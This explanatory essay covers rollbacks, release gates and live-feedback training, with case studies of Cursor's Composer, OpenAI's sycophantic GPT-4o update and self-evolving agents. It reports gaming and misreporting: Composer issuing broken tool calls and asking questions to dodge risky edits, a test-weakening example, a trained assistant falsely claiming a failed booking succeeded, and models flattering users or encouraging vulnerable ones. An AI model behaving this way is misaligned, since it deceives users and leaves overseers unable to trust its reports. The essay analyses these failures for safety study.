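If the reset policy earns 1 for a successful return and 0 for a failure, Q_reset is roughly the probability of getting back. With Q_min at 0.4, the program allows an action that leaves a 60% chance of return and blocks one that leaves 30%. When it blocks an action, the reset policy takes over. The set of allowed actions resembles the recoverable region in Simplex, except that the robot learns the boundary from experience and nobody has proved that the boundary is correct.

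The estimates are least reliable in states the robot has never visited, so the researchers train several estimators, as BCOOLER's designers did. A cautious version of the rule blocks an action if any one estimate falls below the threshold. If the reset policy still fails after a set number of attempts, a person has to reset the robot by hand.

In a small grid world, raising Q_min from 0 to 0.4 cut these manual resets by 78% without lengthening the training. On a simulated puck-pushing task, the method reached the same reward as ordinary training with half the manual resets. A simulated running robot beside a cliff needed about a tenth as many and ended with a higher reward. These are good results for saving labour, but each remaining manual reset followed a failure that would have been permanent if nobody could pick the robot up.

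The method also keeps the learner out of good places that it couldn't leave. In another grid world with two equally rewarding goals, the reset policy steered the robot away from the goal it couldn't leave. In the example with the two doors, a well-trained reset policy would block both, so the learner would stay in the corridor.

Of all these methods, learned resets come closest to rolling back the surroundings as well as the software, but they make an ordinary rollback riskier. During training, the reset policy learns to return from more distant states, and the robot goes further. If an operator restores last week's policies while the robot is far from its starting state, the old reset policy may be unable to return it. The operator should use the current reset policy to return the robot to its starting state before loading the old version.

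## Cursor's coding model, retrained on its users every few hours

A system that learns by editing computer code can make mistakes more safely than a robot beside a cliff, because a programmer can usually reject or undo a bad edit. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI models, has used this freedom to train two models on its customers. Tab suggests the programmer's next change. Composer is an agent that takes a written request, reads files, runs commands and edits the code itself.

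### Tab and the value of showing nothing

Tab runs whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, and it handles over 400 million requests a day. The programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Wrong suggestions are distracting, so Cursor wanted fewer of them. Parth Thakkar found in 2022 that GitHub Copilot, a rival tool, filtered its suggestions with a separate small model, which scored each situation, and showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor instead trained Tab itself to withhold suggestions, as Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*.

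They used a policy gradient, the method from the example of the online shop. In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Tab should show a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance, because its expected reward is 0.15, but not one with a 10% chance, because its expected reward is −0.15. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's length and on jumps to other places in the code.

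Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release each new version to users and collect their reactions for the next training step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the benefit was almost entirely fewer interruptions. For example, if users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, the number of unwanted suggestions would have fallen from 70 to about 49.

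### The five-hour cycle

Composer first practises on simulated programming tasks. It is fairly easy to simulate a programmer's computer but much harder to simulate the programmer, according to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. In March 2026 they described a further stage of training that uses real customers:

1. Cursor serves the current checkpoint to users.
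2. It collects billions of tokens from their interactions with that checkpoint.
3. It converts the users' responses into rewards.
4. It calculates how to adjust all the model's weights and updates them.
5. It runs the new version through a set of evaluations to check for significant regressions.
6. If the results are good, it deploys the new version, and the cycle starts again.

One cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day.

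This stage can only improve a model that already works well. People won't use a bad model, so it would get no feedback to learn from, as Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, explains in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. Cursor therefore first teaches Composer to reason and use tools in simulation. But Cassano says the model can sometimes detect that it is in an artificial environment, where it tries tricks that it wouldn't use with a customer.

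### Why the data must be fresh and plentiful

Training is on-policy when the data come from the model being updated. A policy gradient estimates which small change would improve the model that produced the data. Once the developers make that change, the model behaves differently, and the old conversations contain no reactions to its new behaviour.

Suppose Composer asks a clarifying question in 5% of conversations, mostly when the request is unclear, and users respond well. The next update makes it ask more often. At 20%, it would be asking even when requests were clear, but the old data contain only the questions that users welcomed. Training on those data again would push the rate even higher. Jackson and colleagues give this kind of overshoot as a reason to keep the data fully or almost fully on-policy.

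The live cycle wastes computing time because, Cassano says, the GPUs sit idle for long periods. In simulation, Cursor keeps its GPUs busy by generating new attempts and updating the model at the same time, but some of the data are then slightly out of date.

The live signal is also noisy, partly because each request gets only one attempt. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which provides computing infrastructure for Composer, contrasts this with simulation, where a model might try the same task 16 times. If 12 attempts succeed, the average score is 0.75. A success then counts as 0.25 above average and a failure as 0.75 below it, so the difficulty of the task cancels out. When a customer is unhappy with a single attempt, Composer may have done badly, the task may have been nearly impossible, or the customer may have been in a bad mood. Averaging reduces this noise only with the square root of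 the number of conversations, so halving it takes four times as many.

Cursor ran an A/B test of the result on Composer 1.5, giving some users one version and some another. These users were using Auto, a setting that lets Cursor choose the model.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

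An A/B test is a better comparison than a before-and-after figure, because both versions face the same mix of work. But the company reported these numbers itself, without baseline rates, sample sizes or margins of error. The second measure is ambiguous, since a user who gives up in frustration doesn't send a follow-up either.

### Broken tool calls

Composer reads files and runs commands by issuing tool calls, which must follow a set format. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. Composer then learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures never counted against it.

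The update rule from the shop example shows where the incentive came from. Each example changes the weights in proportion to r − b, its reward minus the average reward. A discarded example changes nothing, so it has the same effect as an example with average reward. Suppose a success earns 1, a failure earns 0 and the average over all tasks is 0.6. The table gives the average r − b for each response. The numbers are illustrative because Cursor has not published its reward.

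| Response | Task with a 90% chance of success | Task with a 20% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine attempt | +0.3 | −0.4 |
| Broken call, discarded | 0 | 0 |
| Broken call, counted as a failure | −0.6 | −0.6 |

When broken calls are discarded, a genuine attempt is the better choice on the easy task, but a broken call is better on the hard one. Training therefore makes broken calls more common on hard tasks. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples, as in the last row, which makes a genuine attempt better on both tasks. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they noticed the problem.

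### Questions instead of edits

The second hack was harder to recognize because asking clarifying questions is often desirable. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made. If it asked a question instead of attempting a risky edit, it wrote no code and so couldn't lose reward for bad code. Composer learned to put off risky edits this way.

Tab's reward has a similar feature by design, since showing nothing earns 0 and a suggestion earns more than that once its chance of acceptance passes 25%. A programmer who sees no Tab suggestion carries on typing, but a Composer user has asked for something and is waiting for it. Jackson and colleagues also say that a quirk in their reward function meant the incentive to ask never reversed.

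They don't describe the quirk, but a reward that only penalized bad edits would have this effect. If a rejected edit scored −1 and an accepted edit scored 0, an edit with a 95% chance of acceptance would average −0.05. A question would score 0, which is better than any edit that had some chance of rejection.

Cursor noticed the problem by monitoring how often Composer edited code. The company says this rate falls steeply without intervention. It changed the reward function to stabilize the rate but hasn't published the new formula. Simply penalizing questions could have made Composer edit too readily, and Cursor also wants it to ask when a request is ambiguous and to avoid unnecessary edits. Lee Robinson, who works on model behaviour at Cursor, says in a talk summarized in AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026) that users differ in how often they want an agent to push back or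 ask for clarification.

### Why restoring a checkpoint would not have been enough

Suppose Composer edits code in 80% of conversations, and 20 updates under the faulty reward reduce this to 60%. At five hours each, those updates take about four days. Cursor can return the rate to 80% immediately by restoring the checkpoint from before the decline, but if training then resumes with the same reward, the rate will be close to 60% again four days later.

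Some loss spikes in pre-training, by contrast, went away after a rollback alone, apparently because the restarted run reached the same steps with different weights. A faulty reward pushes the model in the same direction in every batch, so retraining after a rollback tends to repeat the problem. Large batches make this more likely because they average out random variation that might have led the second run to a different result.

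The same applies to the broken tool calls. An earlier checkpoint would issue fewer of them, but the data pipeline would still discard each one, and on a hard task a broken call would still be better for the model than attempting the task. The fault was in the program that prepared the training data, and a checkpoint doesn't include that program.

A rollback is still useful alongside a repaired reward because it removes the bad habit at once. Further training takes several cycles to remove it, and customers have to put up with it until then. Combining the two is simpler for Cursor than for the shop, which had to decide whether to keep Monday's ratings, because Cursor trains on-policy and would collect new conversations from the restored model anyway. Jackson and colleagues mention only the changes to the reward, so it isn't clear whether Cursor also went back to an earlier checkpoint.

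### Are real users harder to fool?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, because every stage between the user and the reward can contain a loophole. But they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with, because real users want their work done and notice when it isn't, whereas in simulation a model that cheats just gets a higher score. Each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report" that helps the company improve its training.

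Cursor's own examples give this argument only limited support. Users who received a broken tool call or a needless question may well have been annoyed, but the reward didn't reflect it, because the pipeline discarded the evidence in the first case and the reward counted bad edits but not missing ones in the second. The only means of detection Cursor reports is its own monitoring of the editing rate. Cursor also says that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want. That is true, but the reward didn't capture what users wanted in either of these cases.

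Simulation also has more defences than they suggest. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes tasks in which the company deleted a feature from a program and asked the model to rebuild it. In one, the model found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover the signature of a deleted function. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct an outside software library's interface. Cursor found both workarounds with AI-based monitoring tools. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) also describes how Cursor watched for odd habits during simulated training, such as long passages of reasoning left in code comments, and added rewards to correct them.

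Programming has one advantage as a source of feedback. A pleasant manner can less easily influence whether people keep an edit in the codebase than what star rating they give. Users of a general chatbot may reward flattery, as the GPT-4o update showed.

Real users are a good check on faults that get in their way immediately, but they may like a fault that saves them work now and causes trouble later. For example, if a programmer asks Composer to fix a failing test, it might weaken the test until the broken program passes. The programmer sees the test pass, thanks the agent and keeps the edit. Every measure in Cursor's table could improve, including latency, since weakening a test is quicker than finding a bug. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but a security hole may take months to discover.

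Cursor expects the feedback to change as agents take on longer jobs. Users will respond less often and after a longer wait, but they will judge a finished result, which should make some shortcuts easier to spot.

### A gate before release, but no automatic return

A new version must pass the evaluations in step 5 before it is released. These include CursorBench, a collection of tasks from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers. Like real requests, the tasks are large but briefly described. The median task changes 181 lines of code and has a 390-character description. Jackson and colleagues don't describe any system that automatically restores the previous version if a new one does badly after release.

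The versions that asked more and more questions presumably passed this gate, since the habit developed during live training. The gate may have missed the change because it was too gradual. If every release edited code 1% less often than the last, no single comparison would look alarming, but after five days and 24 releases the rate would be 21% lower. The gate also needs to test for the right fault. Cursor's technical report for Composer 2 lists an "eager editing" evaluation, which checks that the model leaves the code alone when the user has only asked a question. On its own, that test would favour a model that had stopped editing.

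An automatic revert after release would need a trigger, and a live comparison may be too slow to provide one. If 10% of conversations include a dissatisfied follow-up, then by a standard sample-size calculation Cursor would need about 140,000 conversations with each version for an 80% chance of detecting a relative change of 3.13%, the size of the improvement it reported. Detecting a change a tenth as large would take about 14 million with each version. Cursor might well release the next version before it had finished comparing the last two. A serious failure would show up much sooner, so an automatic revert would be most useful for sudden breakdowns. To detect slow drift, Cursor would do better to compare the current version with one from several weeks earlier.

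A gate also becomes less reliable if the model has seen the test material. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* discloses that the training data for that model accidentally included an earlier snapshot of the company's codebase, which gave it an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench. Cursor left the benchmark out of the published results and removed the snapshot from the data for future models.

Cursor and SpaceXAI developed Grok 4.5 together, and its training included trillions of tokens of Cursor data. The announcement describes RL in constructed environments but doesn't mention updates every few hours, so it is unclear whether Cursor trains this newer model on live users as it did Composer. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August (Cursor, 2026), and the editor became Grok Build in November (Engadget, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026).

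## The GPT-4o update that was withdrawn in April 2025

Programmers who use Cursor often find out quickly when an edit doesn't work, but people who ask a general chatbot for advice may like a bad answer. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them whether or not they were right. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that when someone mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), acknowledges that the model also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

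### From release to rollback

OpenAI's staff called the update HH. It replaced GG, a version from late March. Most of the timeline below comes from the post-mortem, and the time of completion comes from Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025).

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing HH |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the release |
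| Saturday and Sunday | Monitored usage, internal signals and user feedback |
| Late on Sunday 27 April | Changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery |
| Monday 28 April | Began restoring GG, which took about 24 hours |
| Late on Tuesday 29 April | Had GG running for all users |

The system prompt is a set of instructions that the model receives before each conversation. Changing it was a forward fix, and a quick one because it required no training. People made both decisions after reading the complaints and the early data, without any automatic trigger.

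GPT-4o also didn't learn while people used it. OpenAI collected ratings and other data, trained a new version separately, tested it and then released it. OpenAI had released five major updates since May 2024, or about one every two or three months, whereas Cursor could release several versions of Composer a day. Rolling back GPT-4o was simpler than rolling back a model that learns while in use, because no ongoing training could push the restored version back towards flattery.

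### Several changes that each looked good

After a model has learned to predict text, OpenAI trains it on examples of good answers and then uses RL. Several reward signals rate the model's answers on qualities such as correctness, safety and popularity with users.

The HH update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

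OpenAI tests many small adjustments separately before combining them, so it can miss this kind of fault until the combined model is ready. Suppose the old mix of rewards scores a frank answer 0.30 higher than a flattering one, and three changes each reduce that lead by 0.12:

After any one change: 0.30 − 0.12 = 0.18

After all three: 0.30 − 0.36 = −0.06

Each change looks harmless by itself because the frank answer still scores higher. With all three combined, training favours the flattering answer. These numbers are invented because OpenAI hasn't published its own.

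OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and its post-mortem reports no experiment that removed the changes one at a time. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post about OpenAI's article of the same name, Willison (2025) was surprised that the update seemed to be the first to use thumbs ratings as a reward. In a comment collected in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, noted the same thing and called any use of thumbs-up data risky.

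The new reward is probably not the whole explanation, because GG was already sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at the time that "the last couple of" updates were sycophantic. User approval had also influenced training in another way, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*. OpenAI trained updates to GPT-4o on millions of comparisons in which users chose between two slightly different answers.

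### How HH passed its tests

OpenAI's offline evaluations run each candidate on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, chat and personality. HH did well on them, but none specifically measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it. The company was researching related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but hadn't made this research part of the release process. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

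The safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mainly with malicious users, such as someone seeking help with a cyberattack. They also covered questions about suicide and health. OpenAI had some tests for deception and false statements but used them mostly to track progress rather than to block releases.

OpenAI next gave a few of the best-scoring candidates to small groups of users in an A/B test. According to four employees interviewed by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. The test was very unlikely to expose the flattery, because thumbs ratings were both a reward in training and a measure in the test. If flattery brings users back, choosing the candidate with the most returning users also favours flattery, regardless of what the training rewarded.

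The last check was a trial by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, whose members thought HH felt off. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. In both accounts, OpenAI released HH despite the testers' doubts because its A/B results were good. Willison considers this the biggest mistake. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, so it is hard to say how reliable such doubts are as a warning.

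### A trigger needs the right measurement

An automatic rollback based on OpenAI's usual metrics probably wouldn't have helped. A monitor watching for a fall in approval or daily return wouldn't have triggered, because HH had better results. It might even have registered the return of GG as a decline and reinstated HH. Adjusting the alarm threshold can't solve this, because nobody measured the fault itself and the metrics OpenAI did use improved with it.

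In a joint study, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study doesn't establish that heavy use caused these outcomes, but if a company measured satisfaction by daily visits, it would count these people as satisfied.

Public complaints alerted OpenAI to HH's flattery, partly because it was absurd enough for people to share examples. GG, which flattered users less, had been in use for about a month without a rollback. In March, Altman and other executives had received emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had. At the time, OpenAI's investigators were looking for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, but not yet for signs of psychological distress in conversations.

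### What models learn from ratings

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, tested the effects of training Meta's chatbot on users' approval. Users can attach a heart to an answer, and do so for about one in 1,000. The researchers trained a small language model on a million examples to predict whether an answer would get a heart. They then used its predictions as a reward for a larger, 70-billion-parameter model, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. For each prompt, the larger model wrote four answers, and training moved it towards the best-scoring one.

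The experiment compared three versions that differed only in the weight of the heart reward. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users. The helpfulness figures come from a separate test scored by a reward model.

| Weight of heart reward | Hearts per million answers | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 1,000 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | About 1,097 | −4% | 2.0% |
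| 0.3 | About 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

The increase at the higher weight is far too large to be chance. At the lower weight, the 95% confidence interval runs from an increase of less than 1% to one of almost 19%. Both trained versions also did worse on safety.

People often leave a heart when they finish a conversation, and in the training data an answer containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to get one. The trained models therefore became more likely to end conversations and asked about half as many follow-up questions. At the higher weight, the model sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing. HH had nearly the opposite fault, since Model Behavior found it too eager to keep people talking. A developer can't rely on a standard list of faults to test for, because the fault depends on which signal the model learns to increase.

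Han and colleagues also found that, across ten earlier versions of the model, their predictor's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the number of hearts each version actually received. They suggest using the predictor to help decide whether to release new models, as long as separate tests cover helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. Those tests are essential because the ten versions had not been trained on the heart score, and a release check based only on that score would have ranked the model that kept saying goodbye highest.

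Averages can also hide harm to a small group. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on ratings from users simulated by other language models (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). Each round of training used conversations with the latest version of the chatbot.

In one experiment, users asked a chatbot therapist about harmful impulses such as drug use or violence. Only 2% of them, whose descriptions marked them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, rewarded it for encouraging the impulse. The model learned to recognize these users and encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Simple arithmetic explains the incentive. If a good rating counts as 1 and a bad one as −1, and each group always rewards its preferred kind of answer, the average rewards are:

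Encourage nobody: 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96

Encourage everybody: 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96

Encourage only the vulnerable 2%: 0.98 + 0.02 = 1.00

Targeting the vulnerable users earns the most reward but raises the average by only 0.04. A company could easily mistake that for an ordinary improvement.

Williams and colleagues then ran public tests for sycophancy and toxic language on the model trained with 2% vulnerable users. It scored the same as before training. The tests lacked the cues that set off the harmful behaviour. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training improved some test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data.

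Another safeguard used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. It worked in some settings, but in others the assistant learned a different harmful behavior. In a booking task, the assistant's booking tool failed, but users couldn't see the error. Without the filter, the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Training with the filter stopped the lying, but the assistant learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

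These experiments show that such behaviour can develop, but they can't show how common it is. The users were simulated, the researchers chose situations where they expected trouble, and the models were much smaller than GPT-4o. Real users' ratings may also be less consistent, which would make vulnerable users harder to identify. Even so, the results give reason to doubt that a general sycophancy test would be enough. Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, similarly asks in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* what the company's tests would have found if it had run them.

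### Choosing a version to restore

OpenAI took a day to roll back the update, to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. During that time, some people presumably still had the withdrawn update while others already had the earlier version. A thumbs-down from Monday evening could refer to either version, so developers who want to learn from such ratings have to record which version gave each answer.

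Going back to GG did not remove all the sycophancy. An older version might have flattered users less, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to lose GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. The improvements and the flattery were in the same weights, so no saved version had the improvements without the flattery. To separate them, OpenAI would have had to retrain the model with different rewards or rely on instructions in the system prompt.

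GG was therefore the most recent version without HH's extra flattery, but nobody had established that it was safe. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT continued to reinforce some people's delusions through the spring and summer. Their newspaper, The New York Times, found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Some of this happened before the rollback, and the cases alone don't prove that ChatGPT caused the crises. But they show that GG would have been a poor baseline for a gate, because an equally sycophantic successor would have passed.

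### When people want the old version back

HH was in full use for only a few days, and its most vocal users welcomed its removal. Removing GPT-4o itself was much harder. On Thursday 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and took GPT-4o out of ChatGPT. Many people found the new model cold. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a popular Reddit post by someone who said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. By Sunday, Altman had promised to bring GPT-4o back, and paying subscribers regained access.

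Altman admitted that OpenAI had underestimated how much people valued GPT-4o's qualities, even though GPT-5 performed better in most ways, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Heath (2025) that withdrawing GPT-4o without a transition had been "a miss" (*ChatGPT won’t remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash*). OpenAI promised to give notice before removing models in future.

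Some of the disruption was practical. OpenAI (2026) says in its later retirement notice that subscribers had wanted more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model. A person who has spent months learning how to phrase requests for one version has to learn again when that version is replaced, whether by a newer or an older one. This disruption probably grows the longer a version is in use, which is another reason to detect a bad update early. By August, GPT-4o had been available for 15 months, long enough for people to form habits and attachments around it.

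Users' attachment also made it harder to withdraw a version that was harming some people. The Decoder describes a man who says GPT-4o talked him out of suicide, and reports that OpenAI officials privately found the model's potential for harm hard to contain. Its tendency to mirror and encourage users contributed to both its popularity and its dangers. A company that measures only demand for an old version can't tell how much of that demand comes from dependence.

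OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice. By then, only 0.1% of ChatGPT users chose it on a given day, although that could still be hundreds of thousands of people. More than 20,000 people signed petitions against its removal or related removals. Outside developers kept access to the model. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026), business and education customers had until 3 April to replace it in their customized assistants.

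### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even if the evidence came from testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It planned to let volunteers try some updates early and promised to explain the known limitations of even small updates. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* now covers small changes, such as an adjustment to the response style of GPT-5.2 Instant in February 2026.

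Later models appear less sycophantic. OpenAI says GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with GPT-4o, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report. Independent researchers from the City University of New York and King's College London found that GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce apparent delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence.

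The improvement was weaker in long conversations. Psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with the non-profit Common Sense Media, found in October 2025 that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems but couldn't detect harmful patterns that developed over many exchanges. OpenAI said it had made its safeguards more reliable in such conversations. It has since reported that newer models followed its policies in about 99% of answers in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model.

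These comparisons of models don't test whether OpenAI's release process would now stop another update like HH. To judge that, outsiders would need to know what OpenAI decided to do with a candidate that users liked and testers distrusted.

The commercial pressure to release such a candidate remained. In October 2025, Turley told employees that the safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. He linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year. User feedback also still influenced the changes in tone and conversational flow in GPT-5.3 Instant, released in 2026, according to OpenAI's notes, but the notes don't say whether thumbs ratings served as a reward.

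## Robots and software agents that adopt their own updates

OpenAI's staff trained, tested and released each update to GPT-4o. Some agents change while they work, without a new release, in four main ways:

- They store experience. After a task, the agent writes a short note on how it did it, and it reads the note before similar tasks.
- They rewrite their own prompts, for example by adding an instruction that seemed to help.
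- They add or retrain skills. A robot might replace its gripping policy with one trained on last week's attempts.
- They fine-tune a small model on its recent mistakes.

The agent may also judge its own changes. Lonkar warns that an agent can confirm its own mistakes if it proposes and evaluates a change using overlapping evidence.

### How harmless experience makes agents less safe

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested how stored experience affects safety. Their agents worked through ordinary tasks, such as finding their way around websites, and saved notes on what they had done. For each later task x, the program retrieved the three most relevant notes, M(x), and added them to the prompt:

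y = π([x; M(x)])

Here π is the language model, whose weights never changed, and y is its answer. The researchers then gave the agents harmful tasks and measured how often the attack succeeded, with GPT-4o as the judge. Two of the benchmarks test web agents, and SafeAgentBench tests agents that act in a simulated household. The table gives these rates in percent before and after the agents gathered experience.

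| Model | BrowserART | Agent-SafetyBench (web tasks) | SafeAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 → 50 | 56.9 → 63.6 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 → 23 | 34.6 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 → 61 | 39.7 → 42.5 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 → 53 | 45.9 → 51.1 | 25.3 → 28.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62 → 76 | 51.8 → 54.2 | 20.1 → 27.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62 → 73 | 56.2 → 58.1 | 20.4 → 29.0 |
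| Qwen3-8B | 65 → 77 | 56.6 → 58.4 | 15.6 → 21.2 |

The rate rose in all 21 comparisons, although none of the notes came from a harmful task. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may have different starting rates. But the rate rose consistently across models from four developers, which suggests that the effect isn't specific to one model.

Zhao and colleagues examined the cases where notes had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most of the notes described how to do a task but not when to stop. For example, a note on lighting a stove is harmless in ordinary use but becomes dangerous when someone asks the agent to start a fire. In a minority of cases, the notes had only taught the agent the right output format, which let it complete a harmful task it had previously failed. These made up as many as 17% of cases on BrowserART and between 18% and 39% on SafeAgentBench, so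 part of the rise in unsafe responses reflects greater competence rather than less caution.

Longer prompts can also make a model behave worse, so the researchers replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o's rate on BrowserART was 37% without notes, 51% with notes it had collected during use and 38% with the extra instructions. The content of the notes therefore caused most of the increase. Deleting the notes should return the agent to roughly its earlier level of safety, but would also remove everything useful it had learned.

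It is harder to notice that the notes need deleting. A gate that checked each note for harmful content would accept all of them. Zhao and colleagues found that retrieving more notes at a time made GPT-4o less safe. Developers would have to keep testing the agent, together with its memory, on harmful requests. When agents kept adding notes during use, their attack success rates rose early and stayed high, even in runs of more than 800 steps.

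Notes about refusing harmful tasks kept the rate down, but the agent then completed fewer ordinary tasks. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) found an extreme version of this trade-off in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*. Their safety filter for a simulated robot eliminated at least 98% of rule violations on five of six tasks, but only by cancelling almost every movement. They had placed a forbidden zone in the middle of the robot's workspace, and their original test counted violations without checking whether the robot finished its task. An update that makes an agent useless could likewise pass a gate that measures only safety.

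### A gate and a rollback on the same robot

Qin and colleagues also compared a gate with automatic rollback. In their simulation, a robot with two arms had to put a peg into a hole. Four learned policies took turns controlling it, and RL retrained them in each of 13 rounds. In rounds 5, 8 and 11, the researchers damaged the new version by adding random noise to its weights. They tried three ways of handling new versions:

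- With no protection, every new version went into use.
- With the gate, the new and current versions each attempted the task 30 times. The new one went into use only if its average reward was no more than 10% below the current one's.
- With rollback, every new version went into use. If the reward then fell more than 15% below the median of the last three rounds, the system restored the previous version.

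| Method | Average drop in reward | Damaged versions stopped or reversed | Average recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 14.5% | – | 0.9 rounds |
| Gate | None (1.0% rise) | 12 of 12 | None needed |
| Rollback | 17.6% | 9 of 12 | 0.9 rounds |

Rollback couldn't prevent the drop because it was triggered only after the drop occurred. The difference between 17.6% and 14.5% is small compared with the variation between runs, so it doesn't show that rollback made things worse. Rollback also didn't speed up recovery, since in all but one case ordinary retraining repaired the damage in about one round too. This may be true only for damage from random noise. Retraining with a faulty reward, as in Cursor's case, would reinforce the damage.

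The experiment is small, with four runs per method. All three of rollback's misses came from the same run, where the measured drops of 6.0%, 9.5% and 13.4% were below the 15% trigger. The gate's perfect score is also less impressive because the researchers had chosen the amount of noise so that a damaged version would fail the 10% test. The actual losses ranged from 16% to 36%.

The gate's downside is more informative. It rejected 9 of 40 undamaged versions, and all nine rejections occurred in two of the four runs. Ordinary training can also make a policy worse, so nobody knows how many of the nine were improvements.

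Both methods allow small losses. When the researchers tried milder noise, the rollback detector never reacted to the mildest damage, which caused a loss of less than 15%. With the gate, as with Cursor's releases, small losses can also add up. Five updates in a row that each reduce reward by 9% could all pass and leave the robot with about 62% of its original reward (0.91⁵ ≈ 0.62).

### Several tests before an update takes control

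*Governed Capability Evolution* combines gates and rollback in one sequence. A new version of a robot's skill first goes through compatibility checks and sandbox tests. It then runs in shadow mode while the old version controls the robot. If it passes, it takes over under monitoring, and the system can still restore the old version. Sandbox tests missed 40% of the regressions, which appeared only in shadow mode.

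When the simulated robot adopted every new version immediately, it completed 72.9% of its tasks, but by the final round 60% of activations were unsafe. With the full sequence, it completed 67.4% and had no unsafe activations. The researchers built both the faulty updates and the checks for them, so this result may not hold for faults that nobody anticipated. They also report 15 repetitions in the summary but 5 in the methods.

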